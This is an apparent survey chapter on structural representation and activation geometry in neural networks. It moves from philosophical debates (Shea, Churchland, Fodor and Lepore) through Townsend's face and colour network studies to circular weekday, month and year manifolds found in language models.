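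They have a stronger answer to another critic, Kohár, who argues that the vehicle's own structure explains success and its similarity to the target adds nothing. They reply that similarity is a relation between two things, so the vehicle alone cannot determine it. The single-rule network supports this reply. After the swap it gets four answers right, but if the calendar also put Wednesday before Tuesday, the same ring and rule would get all seven right. Explaining the score therefore requires mentioning both the ring and the week. Mamak and Miłkowski add that the closest match is not always the best, because a representation that copies every detail of its target becomes too complex to use.

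In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley thinks that philosophers' existing account of analog representation is also a good account of structural representation. In an analog representation, one magnitude stands for another, and the two rise and fall together. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature in this way, along one dimension. In a greyscale photograph, positions on the paper correspond to positions in the scene, and the shade of grey at each position varies with the amount of light. Maps and three-dimensional models work the same way, so on this account they are the same type of representation as thermometers.

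Under this rule, only the natural order of the magnitudes counts, which rules out a relation defined just to get a match, as with the "linked" fruits. The week is a slightly awkward case because a cycle has no greatest or smallest member. But the number of days between two days is a magnitude, as is the angle between two points on the ring, and the angle grows with the number of days.

Maley acknowledges that his proposal does not determine whether something is a representation. The statue of Nikola Tesla in Maley's office, for example, probably warms and cools with the air but does not represent the air's temperature. He separates the type of a representation from the operations a system performs on it, and argues that Artiga's definitions conflate the two. This separation makes the classification tidier, but showing that a trained network represents the week still requires evidence about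 those operations.

### Whether brains contain such structures

If structural representations are parts of a mechanism, we should be able to find them. Facchin argues that nobody has yet found one in the brain, at any of the levels where researchers look.

He starts with the responses of single neurons. A response would need parts that correspond to parts of its target, and neuroscientists have found no principled way to divide a response into parts. They also don't claim, for example, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar.

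Cortical maps look more promising. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and the touch area has a distorted layout of the body. Maley counts such maps as structural representations. Facchin and Artiga object that the layout may only save wiring or energy. If we moved the cells but preserved their connections, the brain would work as before.

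Facchin also cites an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who connected infrared sensors to the touch area of rats' brains. The connections matched the body's layout in some rats but not in others, and all the rats eventually succeeded at the task. Those with matching connections learned faster. This is a problem for Facchin because fast learning is a kind of success. He replies that it would be strange for the match to matter only during learning. He also acknowledges that the experiment changed both the layout and which sensors fed which neurons.

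The hippocampus avoids this objection because the co-activation of its cells, unlike their position, affects what the network does. Facchin instead objects that place cells do not map one-to-one onto places, since they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. In a distributed code, every unit responds to more than one thing. The obvious response is to treat patterns of activity over many units as the vehicles of representation, and to look for the match in activation space.

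Facchin answers that the points in an activation space are different states of the same neurons. The neurons can be in only one of these states at a time, so the states cannot be parts of a single vehicle. Shea allows a structural representation to be a collection of vehicles, but Facchin replies that such a collection is an abstraction and cannot be a component of a mechanism.

This is a good reason to be careful about calling the whole weekday ring a vehicle, but it is less clear that it counts against exploitation. When the single-rule network reads "Monday", only the Monday point is active, but the rule and the connections that would produce the other points are still present. Which day the network names depends on how the points would be arranged. In a transformer, a sentence that names several days can also produce several of the points in a layer at once, one at each day's token.

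### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams draws two conditions for language models from Shea's account of exploitation. One is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to depend on the internal relation. To illustrate a match without it, Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour. We could then pair someone's neurons with things in the environment so that the differences in colour matched some relation among those things. But no process in the brain takes the difference in colour between two neurons as input, so the colours represent nothing.

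In the seven-rule network, each point affects the output, but the order of the points does not. An experiment that changes one activation vector and finds a different output is therefore not enough to establish causal sensitivity to relations between points, because it may show only that the individual point matters. Evidence of sensitivity to one relation also does not necessarily extend to others. Williams notes that a model might be sensitive to the offset between two vectors (the result of subtracting one from the other) but not to distances in general or to whether one region of activation space lies inside another.

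The other condition, success relevance, requires the system's performance to depend on how well the internal relation matches the target. Williams imagines that distances between activation vectors in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies, so the match does not explain its success.

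This condition also helps with the problem that a ring of seven points matches the notes of a major scale as well as it matches the week. The single-rule network's success in answering questions about days depends on the match with the week. Its answers would be wrong if the calendar changed, but they would be just as good as before if musicians changed the order of the notes.

Use also explains how a structure can misrepresent. If a structure represented whatever it matched, the ring with Tuesday and Wednesday swapped would be an accurate representation of some other cycle, in which Wednesday follows Monday. Arnellos and Moreno (2021), in *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, hold that structures "cannot misrepresent on their own", and that a neural structure has content only if its role in successful behaviour depends on its accuracy. The swapped ring misrepresents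 the week because the network uses it to name the next day, and the swap makes three of its answers wrong.

This explanation needs a standard of success by which even what the system reliably does can count as failure. Williams, again following Shea, takes that standard from the history that made the behaviour stable, as function-based theories of content do. Frogs reliably snap at small black things, but the habit persisted because it caught flies, so a frog that snaps at some other small black thing has failed.

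What counts as success for a language model therefore depends on what its training rewarded. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people have not heard and a model still answers "Warsaw". Williams argues that if its training rewarded only likely continuations of text, the answer is still a success, because most people would write the same thing. If human raters also trained it to give true answers, "Warsaw" is a mistake.

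## Reading distributed activity as positions in a space

Single units make poor vehicles in a distributed code because Shea's definition of structural correspondence requires one item for each vehicle, and a unit can be active for more than one item. In the four-unit code for the chimpanzee, gorilla and cat, the first unit is active for both apes and the third for the chimpanzee and the cat.

The difficulty disappears if we treat the whole pattern as the vehicle. Each pattern corresponds to one animal, and the patterns are related by their distances in activation space. The patterns for the two apes are 1.41 apart, and each is 1.73 from the pattern for the cat, so nearness in the layer matches kinship among the animals, although no single unit represents anything by itself.

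### Rotating the axes

Take the toy layer for Monday, Tuesday and Saturday, and replace its three units with three mixtures of them. Each row below gives the recipe for one new unit:

$$R = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & -2\\ -2 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Old units | New units |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2, 1, 2 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Tuesday | 1, 2, 2 | 2.67, 0.33, 1.33 |
| Saturday | 2, −2, 1 | 1.33, −1.33, −2.33 |

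All nine activations change. Someone who studied the units one at a time would describe the two layers quite differently, and might call the new unit 1 a "Monday unit", since Monday activates it most and activates nothing else. Yet the distances between the days are still 1.41, 3.16 and 4.24. The recipe is a rotation, and any rotation preserves distances, because its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) undoes it:

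$$\|Ra-Rb\|^2=(a-b)^{\top}R^{\top}R\,(a-b)=\|a-b\|^2$$

The two layers are not interchangeable if the network's next step applies a threshold to each unit separately. The result then depends on where the axes lie, which a table of distances does not record. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, regard such abstraction from individual neurons as useful, because brains differ in ways that do not affect what they compute.

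### Churchland's theory and the problem of a common measure

The philosopher Paul Churchland's theory of meaning, now known as state-space semantics, is based on positions in activation space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes two versions of it. In the earlier one, each axis stands for a property. A colour, for example, is represented by a point whose coordinates give the strength of light in several wavelength ranges. This is still unit-by-unit matching, since a pattern's content is just the list of its units' contents.

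A network that Churchland discussed in 1996 does not fit that version well. Garrison Cottrell and a colleague built it to recognise faces, and it correctly identified 98% of new photographs of the eleven people it had learned. Single units in its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) would respond most strongly to images that resembled whole faces rather than noses or chins. The layout of the activation vectors was much easier to interpret. Faces lay apart from other scenes, and male faces apart from female ones. Churchland took a point midway between the average male and average female positions to represent a face of ambiguous gender.

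Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote a 1992 objection from Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore. If two concepts are similar when they have similar positions in the same space, we need to know when two people have the same space. That requires their dimensions to have the same meanings, but sameness of meaning is what the account was supposed to explain. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, give the example of one person who thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second's lacks, and the geometry does not determine how much this matters. The difficulty is even plainer for networks, because we cannot match the axes of a 5-unit layer one-to-one with those of a 25-unit layer.

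In 1998 Churchland dropped the requirement that axes have meanings. In his revised account, content depends on where points lie relative to one another. Suppose two networks sort faces into four families. Joining the average points for the families gives a solid in each network's activation space, and the two networks' representations have the same content if the solids have the same shape, whatever their position or orientation.

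### Correlating tables of distances

Laakso and Cottrell supplied a way to measure such agreement, and published a fuller account of it in 2000. They give two networks the same $m$ inputs and compute the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network, which makes $m(m-1)/2$ distances per network. They then correlate the two lists:

$$s(X,Y)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|,\ \|y_i-y_j\|\big)$$

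The result is 1 if the distances in one network are a perfect linear match for those in the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging either space doesn't change the result. The layers can also have different numbers of units. A layer with two units that puts Tuesday at (0, 0), Monday at (1.18, 0.78) and Saturday at (4.24, 0) has the same three distances as the toy layer with three units, so comparing them gives 1.

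For their main test, they trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The input came in four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three encoded the light a sample reflected at twelve wavelengths. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list from 001 to 627, which was still informative because the list grouped the samples by colour.

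Networks that shared a format but started from different random weights always correlated above 0.87. Networks with different formats correlated above 0.8 if both formats encoded light, and somewhat lower if one used the list numbers. According to Townsend, the 2000 study also found correlations of about 0.9 among networks with different numbers of hidden units, as long as each had at least three. The hidden layers correlated with the inputs at only 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks had rearranged the colours rather than simply copying the input's layout.

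This answers the objection about axes, but Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers the wrong question. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties that things may have, so matching distances show only that two networks are in similar states, whatever those states mean. They have a point, because a ring for the seven notes of a scale and a ring for the seven weekdays would correlate perfectly if we paired C with Monday, D with Tuesday and so on. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such pairings by matching points according to the input that produced them, but the content then depends partly on causal links to the inputs.

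Fodor and Lepore then ask why causal links should not determine the content of every state. If the state for "red" gets its content from red things, the state for "dog" could get its content from dogs, and its position would add nothing. Structure can still reduce the number of links needed. For example, two links and the ring's order are enough to label all seven weekday points. But this reduction makes a difference to the network itself only if the network relies on the order.

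The need for shared inputs is also a practical limitation. Garzón objected in 2003 that people learn the same concepts from different examples, so they have no common list of inputs to compare. Townsend's remedy is to compare the average vector for each category, because two networks can share categories even if they have never received the same example.

Two systems can sometimes be compared even when one system's patterns are unlabelled. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a close relative of Laakso and Cottrell's method used in neuroscience, correlates two systems' tables of pairwise similarities. Townsend describes how Raizada and Connolly (2012) used such tables to match a person's eight brain-scan patterns to eight categories. They tried all 40,320 possible labellings and chose the one that best matched other people's labelled tables. Across six people, they got 44 of 48 labels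 right, where random labelling would average 6. The categories must have been unevenly arranged, because if they had been evenly spaced around a ring, rotating the labels would have left the table unchanged.

None of this establishes how a system works. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If we put those neurons into a larger brain and preserved their connections to one another, the same activity might not make the animal flee, even though the distances among its patterns would not change. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly argue that RSA has led researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms when they compare primate vision with deep networks. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, add that comparing pairs of dissimilarities cannot capture the shape of a space. When a layer stores more features than it has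 dimensions, overlap between feature directions also affects the distances. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the field has many competing measures but still lacks a clear account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

### Clusters, regions or the whole arrangement

Suppose two networks sort their inputs equally well into categories A, B and C, but A lies near B in one network and near C in the other. Whether the networks represent the same things depends on what carries the content.

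Shea's answer is that clusters carry the content. He developed the idea in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) as an improvement on Churchland's theory, and published a version in 2007. Clusters help explain how a network can deal with new inputs. If a new input lands in an existing cluster, the network treats it as it treated the earlier members, even if the input looks unlike anything in the training data. On this view, a cluster's position relative to other clusters doesn't affect its content, so our two networks represent the same things.

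Azhar (2016), whose account Townsend also describes, starts from the network's outputs instead. The weights into the output units divide activation space along flat boundaries, and each resulting region, or polytope, leads to one classification. A region's content is the input class $x$ that contributes most to the mutual information between classes and regions, where the contribution for region $y$ is

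$$P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

For example, suppose two classes have five inputs each. All five from class one fall in region one, along with one from class two. Class one contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.37 to region one, and class two contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = −0.16. The region therefore represents class one, and the class-two input is an error. This is Azhar's reply to the disjunction problem, the objection that the region just means "class one or that class-two input". Again, the arrangement of the regions does not matter.

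*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* applies a related idea in mechanistic interpretability. It divides activation space into regions according to which units are switched on, and suggests that small regions of the space tend to have a single meaning. Because the divisions depend on individual units, the axes matter more here than they do in a table of distances.

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that the whole arrangement of activation vectors matters. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) argued that explaining the mind by neural networks commits one to a resemblance theory of content. In *How do connectionist networks compute?*, O'Brien and Opie (2006) define computation as a causal process whose course depends on what its representations are about. A digital computer achieves this through rules that its designers fit to the meanings of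 arbitrary symbols, whereas an analog computer uses representations that resemble their targets. They class neural networks as analog. On their account, relations among all the activation vectors mirror relations in the task's domain, so our two networks represent their categories differently.

They also looked for resemblance in the weights. Townsend describes one of their networks, which had three hidden units and sorted colours into red, green and blue. The weights into each hidden unit, plotted by wavelength, had roughly the same shape as the average spectrum of one of the three colours. Since a unit's input is an inner product, each unit worked as a filter for light with a spectrum of that shape. But this network had exactly as many hidden units as colours, and Townsend finds the account hard to apply to networks in general.

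The proposals also differ on whether all points within a region have the same content. For Shea and Azhar, every point in a cluster or polytope does, whereas Churchland, like O'Brien and Opie, allows nearby points to differ slightly in content. Opie objects that networks transform points, not regions, so a region can't cause anything. Townsend replies that Shea and Azhar could assign the same content to each point in the region.

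### Townsend's face networks

Philosophers had argued over these proposals with only a handful of networks as examples. Townsend trained about 900 small networks, each with a single hidden layer. Like Laakso and Cottrell, Townsend compared the distances between all activation vectors, but also compared the distances between category averages and the distances within each category.

The face networks learned to name the person in a photograph. One image set, CAFE, has 8 photographs of each of 10 people, and the other, from Yale, has 11 of each of 15. For each set, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units, and 105 smaller ones with 5 to 25. The networks named between 91% and 99% of the photographs held back for testing. These are the average correlations between pairs of networks:

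| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between people's averages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Within each person | 0.66 | 0.87 | Below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks agreed strongly by Laakso and Cottrell's original measure, yet had almost nothing in common in how they arranged the people. Clustering is enough to explain this. The 80 CAFE photographs make 3,160 pairs, of which 280, a proportion of 0.089, show the same person twice. Suppose that each person's photographs all share one point, and that distances between people vary at random, independently in each network, with a standard deviation of 13.5% of their mean. The correlation over all pairs is then

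$$\frac{p}{p+s^2}=\frac{0.089}{0.089+0.018}=0.83$$

where $p$ is the proportion of same-person pairs and $s$ is 0.135. The two networks would therefore score 0.83 just because both keep photographs of the same person together. This weakens the original colour result too, since Laakso and Cottrell's networks also sorted their inputs into categories.

The larger networks arranged the people in similar ways, but it is unclear what this arrangement represents. Townsend ranked the people by their distance from one person and doubted that human observers would rank them the same way.

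### Townsend's colour networks

For colour, Townsend used the spectra of chips from the Munsell system, which arranges colours by hue, lightness and saturation to reflect human judgements. Separate networks learned to name a chip's hue, lightness and saturation. The first set has 627 chips in five hues, and the second has 1,269 chips in ten. Like the smaller face networks, these networks had at most 25 hidden units. Each cell gives the average correlation for the first set and then the second.

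| Comparison | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category averages, between networks | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Chips within a category, between networks | 0.66, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| Category averages, hidden layer and Munsell layout | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Category averages, hidden layer and input | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.88, 0.80 |

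This simplified Munsell layout spaces hues evenly around a circle and places the other two properties at their numerical values on a line. Townsend compared the networks with this layout and did not collect new judgements from people. The ten-hue result is much stronger evidence than the five-hue one, because five hues can be ordered around a circle in only 12 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, while ten can be ordered in 181,440.

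The arrangement of chips within a category was also somewhat similar across networks, although naming the category did not require this. This fits Churchland's view better than the view that all members of a cluster are alike. But his picture of typical examples in the middle of a region is too simple, because the activation vectors tended to gather in the corners and along the edges of the space.

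### Why the colours agreed and the faces did not

The size of the hidden layer is part of the explanation, since face networks with 80 units agreed well. They may have agreed because they all preserved similarities among the photographs. Before training, each hidden unit computes a random mixture of the inputs, and layers with more units preserve distances better. For simple linear mixtures, the typical error in a distance is about $1/\sqrt{2k}$ with $k$ units, which is 32% for 5 units and 8% for 80. Townsend did not report how well the face networks' hidden layers matched their inputs, so this is a guess.

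Size can't be the whole explanation, because colour networks no larger than the small face networks agreed very well. The categories probably matter more. Lightness 5 lies between 4 and 6, and the reflected light changes gradually from one to the next, so a network has to draw boundaries between neighbours. Ten people have no such order, so a network can put a person's photographs almost anywhere, provided they stay apart from everyone else's.

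Neither task directly rewarded a particular arrangement, because the desired output was 1 for the correct category and 0 for all the others, which treats every pair of categories as equally different. The shared order of the colours must therefore have come largely from the light. The last row of the table supports this, since the category averages of the raw spectra already had much the same arrangement as those in the hidden layer. Such an order can also arise without light, since language models receive none and still arrange colour words somewhat as people do.

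But the networks did more than copy their input. In the hue networks, the distances between individual chips in the hidden layer correlated with those in the input at only 0.30 for the first set and 0.20 for the second. Correlations between networks that learned different tasks from the same chips ranged from 0.07 to 0.57. Training apparently preserved the similarities in the light that mattered for the task.

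Churchland's face network may also have learned to separate male and female faces from similarities among the input photographs. Townsend attributes the separation to explicit training on gender. But by Townsend's account, the hidden layer first learned to help reconstruct photographs, and the later training on names and gender set only the weights from the hidden layer to the output. If so, the hidden layer already separated the faces before the network was trained on gender.

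Townsend concludes that the colour results support structural resemblance and contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters are unimportant. The results show that a stable match with the domain can arise without anyone training for it. But Shea's claim was about what determines content, and he could accept the match as a side effect of sorting light. If we swapped the red and green clusters in a hue network, along with their output weights, the network would still name every chip correctly. The same is true of the network with seven separate rules for the weekdays.

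Townsend accepts that the colour networks do not explicitly use these relations, and borrows Cummins's term "unexploited content" for them. Under the stricter standard that a network must exploit the correspondence, the arrangement does not yet represent anything. Even using the relations may not be enough for Shea, who argues in later work that an organised family of representations can make a computation such as addition easier without being a structural representation. Naming hues does not require even this kind of organisation. A better test would be a task such as finding the hue halfway between two others, where disturbing the arrangement would cause mistakes in a network that relied on it.

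## Features that form curves and surfaces in activation space

Townsend's hue networks arranged ten values of a single property around a circle. Much work on language models starts from a simpler picture, in which each feature is either present or absent and has one direction in activation space, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give floppy ears, the Eiffel Tower and being in Arabic as typical examples of such features.

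A single direction can represent whether a text mentions a month, but neither one direction nor a set of perpendicular ones preserves how similar the months are to each other. If one direction held the month's number, January and December would lie at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. If each month had its own direction at right angles to the rest, every pair of months would be equally dissimilar. The same problem arises for hues, and separate directions would also lose the order of years. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes presence-coding, which records whether something is there, from value-coding, which records a quantity such as a city's coordinates.

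Modell and colleagues keep the sum but let each direction vary with the feature's value:

$$\Psi(x)=\sum_f \rho_f(x)\,v_f(x)$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, and $\rho_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$. The unit vector $v_f(x)$ points in a direction that depends on the feature's value. This direction is constant for a feature that is simply present or absent. For a feature such as month or colour, the direction varies, and $v_f$ traces a curve, loop or surface called the feature's representation manifold. Isolating one term of this sum is itself a problem.

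### Weekday and month rings

The best-known examples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found rings with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. In the larger Mistral 7B, they found rings for days and months.

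They also defined such a shape as needing more than one dimension if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude would pass as separate parts if they varied independently, and so would breeds of dog if each had a direction that was active alone. A ring cannot be split in either way because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, a point at the far right of a circle has to be at middle height. On a score that combined both tests, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2.

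To see whether the models used the rings, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day prompts and 125 of the month prompts right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so a model can have the rings without being able to do the arithmetic.

They then fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components at the day's token to a circle. They moved the point to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day. When they put the point at various places inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. These experiments show that the plane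 of the circle carries most of what later layers use to identify the day. A network with a separate rule for each day could also produce these results, if each rule covered a range of angles.

The first component often tracked how strongly the feature was present, so Engels and colleagues suggested that the full shape was more like a cone. Modell and colleagues later rescaled Mistral's vectors to length 1, which removes differences in strength, and plotted three components instead of two. The loops for days and months look like circles in the first two components but also rise and fall along the third.

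### Values with distances between them

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For years, the distance might be the difference $|x-y|$. For dates, it might be the shorter way round the calendar, $\min(|x-y|,\,365-|x-y|)$, so that 31 December is one day from 1 January.

Their first hypothesis, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that a continuous, one-to-one function $\phi$ maps each value to a direction. Nearby values then have nearby directions, and no two values share a direction. If the set of values is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the inverse map is also continuous, so the values and the manifold have the same topology. An interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself, a circle becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet, though any of these shapes may bend.

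The second hypothesis concerns similarity. For any two values $z$ and $z'$ that are close enough together,

$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the values and $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero. In other words, cosine similarity falls as nearby values move apart. The demanding part is that the same $g$ has to work everywhere on the manifold. A step of one year must cost as much similarity in 1910 as in 1990.

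Theorem 1 states that if both hypotheses hold, any path $\eta$ of finite length through the values and the corresponding path $\gamma$ on the manifold satisfy

$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta)$$

where $L$ is length. All path lengths therefore match up to one constant, even if we know almost nothing else about $g$.

The proof starts from short steps. Because the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine. A vector's cosine with itself is 1, so $g(0)=1$, and for small $d$

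$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2=2-2g(d^2)\approx-2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A short step of size $d$ among the values thus becomes a step of about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ on the manifold. If we cut a path of length $L$ into $n$ equal steps, the error in each is at most a constant times $(L/n)^2$, so the total error is at most that constant times $L^2/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose that time runs continuously around a flat, evenly spaced weekly ring. The cosine between two moments $d$ days apart is $\cos(2\pi d/7)$, so each day adds a constant $2\pi/7$, or about 0.90, to the length of the path. Seven days add up to $2\pi$, the circumference of a circle of radius 1.

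The first hypothesis alone is enough for the third grade of structural correspondence, sameness of topology. The two hypotheses together are enough for the fourth, sameness of distances up to scale, if we measure distance along the manifold. But the next layer computes inner products, so the network cannot compute these path lengths in a single step.

The theorem also does not constrain the order of discrete values. If the week consists of seven separate days, no continuous path leads from Monday to Tuesday. Any seven different directions, in any order, then satisfy both hypotheses, because "close enough" can mean less than a day. Researchers found the calendar order of the weekday ring by measurement, and the theory does not predict it unless the ring represents continuous time.

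Engels and colleagues thought that the ring of weekdays might also represent times between days. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. When they pushed a day's point halfway towards its neighbour, the model's predicted hour for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days did not produce intermediate points on the ring either. As a prompt became less definite, the point moved towards the centre of the ring. In terms of the sum above, that looks more like a weaker presence than an intermediate value.

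A further assumption is that a feature's direction depends only on its value. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared the vectors for about 1,000 words after a neutral prompt with those after prompts about, for example, the words' sensory properties. Each word's vector moved in its own direction and by its own amount, and the leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation. They measured whole activation vectors, in which other features change too, so this result does not refute the assumption. The assumption holds fairly well for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven points together. Removing this shared shift reduced the scatter among points for the same day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

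### Tests on colours, dates and years

Modell and colleagues tested their hypotheses on two models. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a piece of text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used layer 7 of GPT2-small, with a sparse autoencoder to separate the years from other features.

In three dimensions, the colours lie roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel, the dates form a loop and the years form a winding curve. The order of the years was checked by linking each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest route through these links from 1900. The rank correlation between these distances and the calendar order was 0.97 by Kendall's measure and above 0.99 by Spearman's, where 1 means complete agreement. The Kendall score means that over 98% of pairs of years were in the right order. This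 is strong evidence that the curve has the topology of a timeline.

For the stricter claim about distances, they compared path lengths on the manifold with distances between values:

| Feature | Distance between values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Shorter way round the year | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Colours | Shorter way round the hue circle | Weak support |
| Years | Difference in years | No regular linear relationship |
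| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation of 0.99 |

Modell and colleagues chose all four distances themselves. They first tried plain differences in years, which failed because recent years were too far apart on the curve. They then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as large as the step from 1900 to 1901.

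The choice of metric matters because of Newman's objection that one could always get a perfect match by defining the distance between two years as the length of curve between them. The logarithm leaves much less freedom, because it is a simple formula and 2019 has a meaning of its own. But it was tried after the first metric had failed on the same years, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

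The choice of scale also affects what we say the curve represents. Both scales put the years in the same order, so the rank correlations cannot distinguish between them. If what the curve represents depends on which distances it matches, it seems to represent how long ago a year was, as seen from 2019, rather than its place in the calendar.

Modell and colleagues left out pale, very bright and ambiguous colour names, and for both colours and dates they kept only the first few principal components of the vectors. The dropped components often had clear structure too, and the researchers suspect that the model's similarities are much richer than any simple metric. Colours, for instance, differ in lightness as well as hue, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes colours in a language model that lie on a bowl-shaped surface with both as dimensions.

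One response is to compare several metrics. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) tested lines, logarithmic lines, semicircles, circles and equally spaced clusters. For each candidate, they fitted a linear map from activation vectors to three dimensions that reproduced the candidate's distances as closely as possible, then measured the mismatch on held-out examples. Dates usually fitted a circle best and durations a logarithmic line, but the researchers had spaced the durations logarithmically, which may have produced that result. For cities, a sphere fitted slightly better than flat and cylindrical maps in all three models.

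The candidate shapes often scored so closely that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to choose the best one. The best shape also changed with the question. The same dates formed a circle when the question was who had done something first, but clusters when it was who was born in spring. The first question did not require a circle, since a line is enough to find the earliest date in a year. The method can also rank only the shapes that researchers choose to test. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes its reference distances from the model's own output probabilities. This avoids guessing a metric for the concept, but it compares the model with itself instead of with the calendar.

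### Why the curves bend

A straight line would be enough to store a year. Modell and colleagues suggest that features form curves instead because the next layer begins with linear operations, and a curve's shape determines which functions of the value those operations can compute.

Suppose that a feature takes values $z$ from 0 to 1. If the layer stores only $z$ along one direction, every linear readout has the form $a+bz$, which rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. No such readout can pick out middle values. If the layer also stores $z^2$ along a second direction, the points lie on a curve, and the readout $4z-4z^2$ peaks in the middle. With $z^3$ along a third, a readout can rise, fall and rise again:

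| Readout | z = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $4z-4z^2$ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| $32z^3-48z^2+18z-1$ | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

With powers of the feature's value up to the $p$th, linear readouts can compute every polynomial of degree $p$ or less in that value. Modell and colleagues add one coordinate for the constant term and another that keeps every vector at length 1. The curve therefore lies in a space of $p+2$ dimensions, although one number still specifies each point on it.

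The same reasoning applies to loops. On a flat ring of months, a linear readout with a cutoff can select only a run of consecutive months, such as spring. It cannot select March and September, the months with an equinox, without also selecting all the months between them on one side. If the loop also rises and falls twice in a third dimension, a readout can select only those two. This is a possible use for the weaving seen in the three-dimensional plots.

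Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turned the idea into a method that finds the functions of a value that linear readouts predict best and uses them to reconstruct the manifold. In Llama 2-7b, linear readouts from the manifold for the release dates of songs, films and books could roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The manifold for places in the United States had readouts that each responded mainly to one state. On a flat map, a linear readout with a cutoff can only divide the country in two along a straight line, so it could not isolate an inland state such as Kansas.

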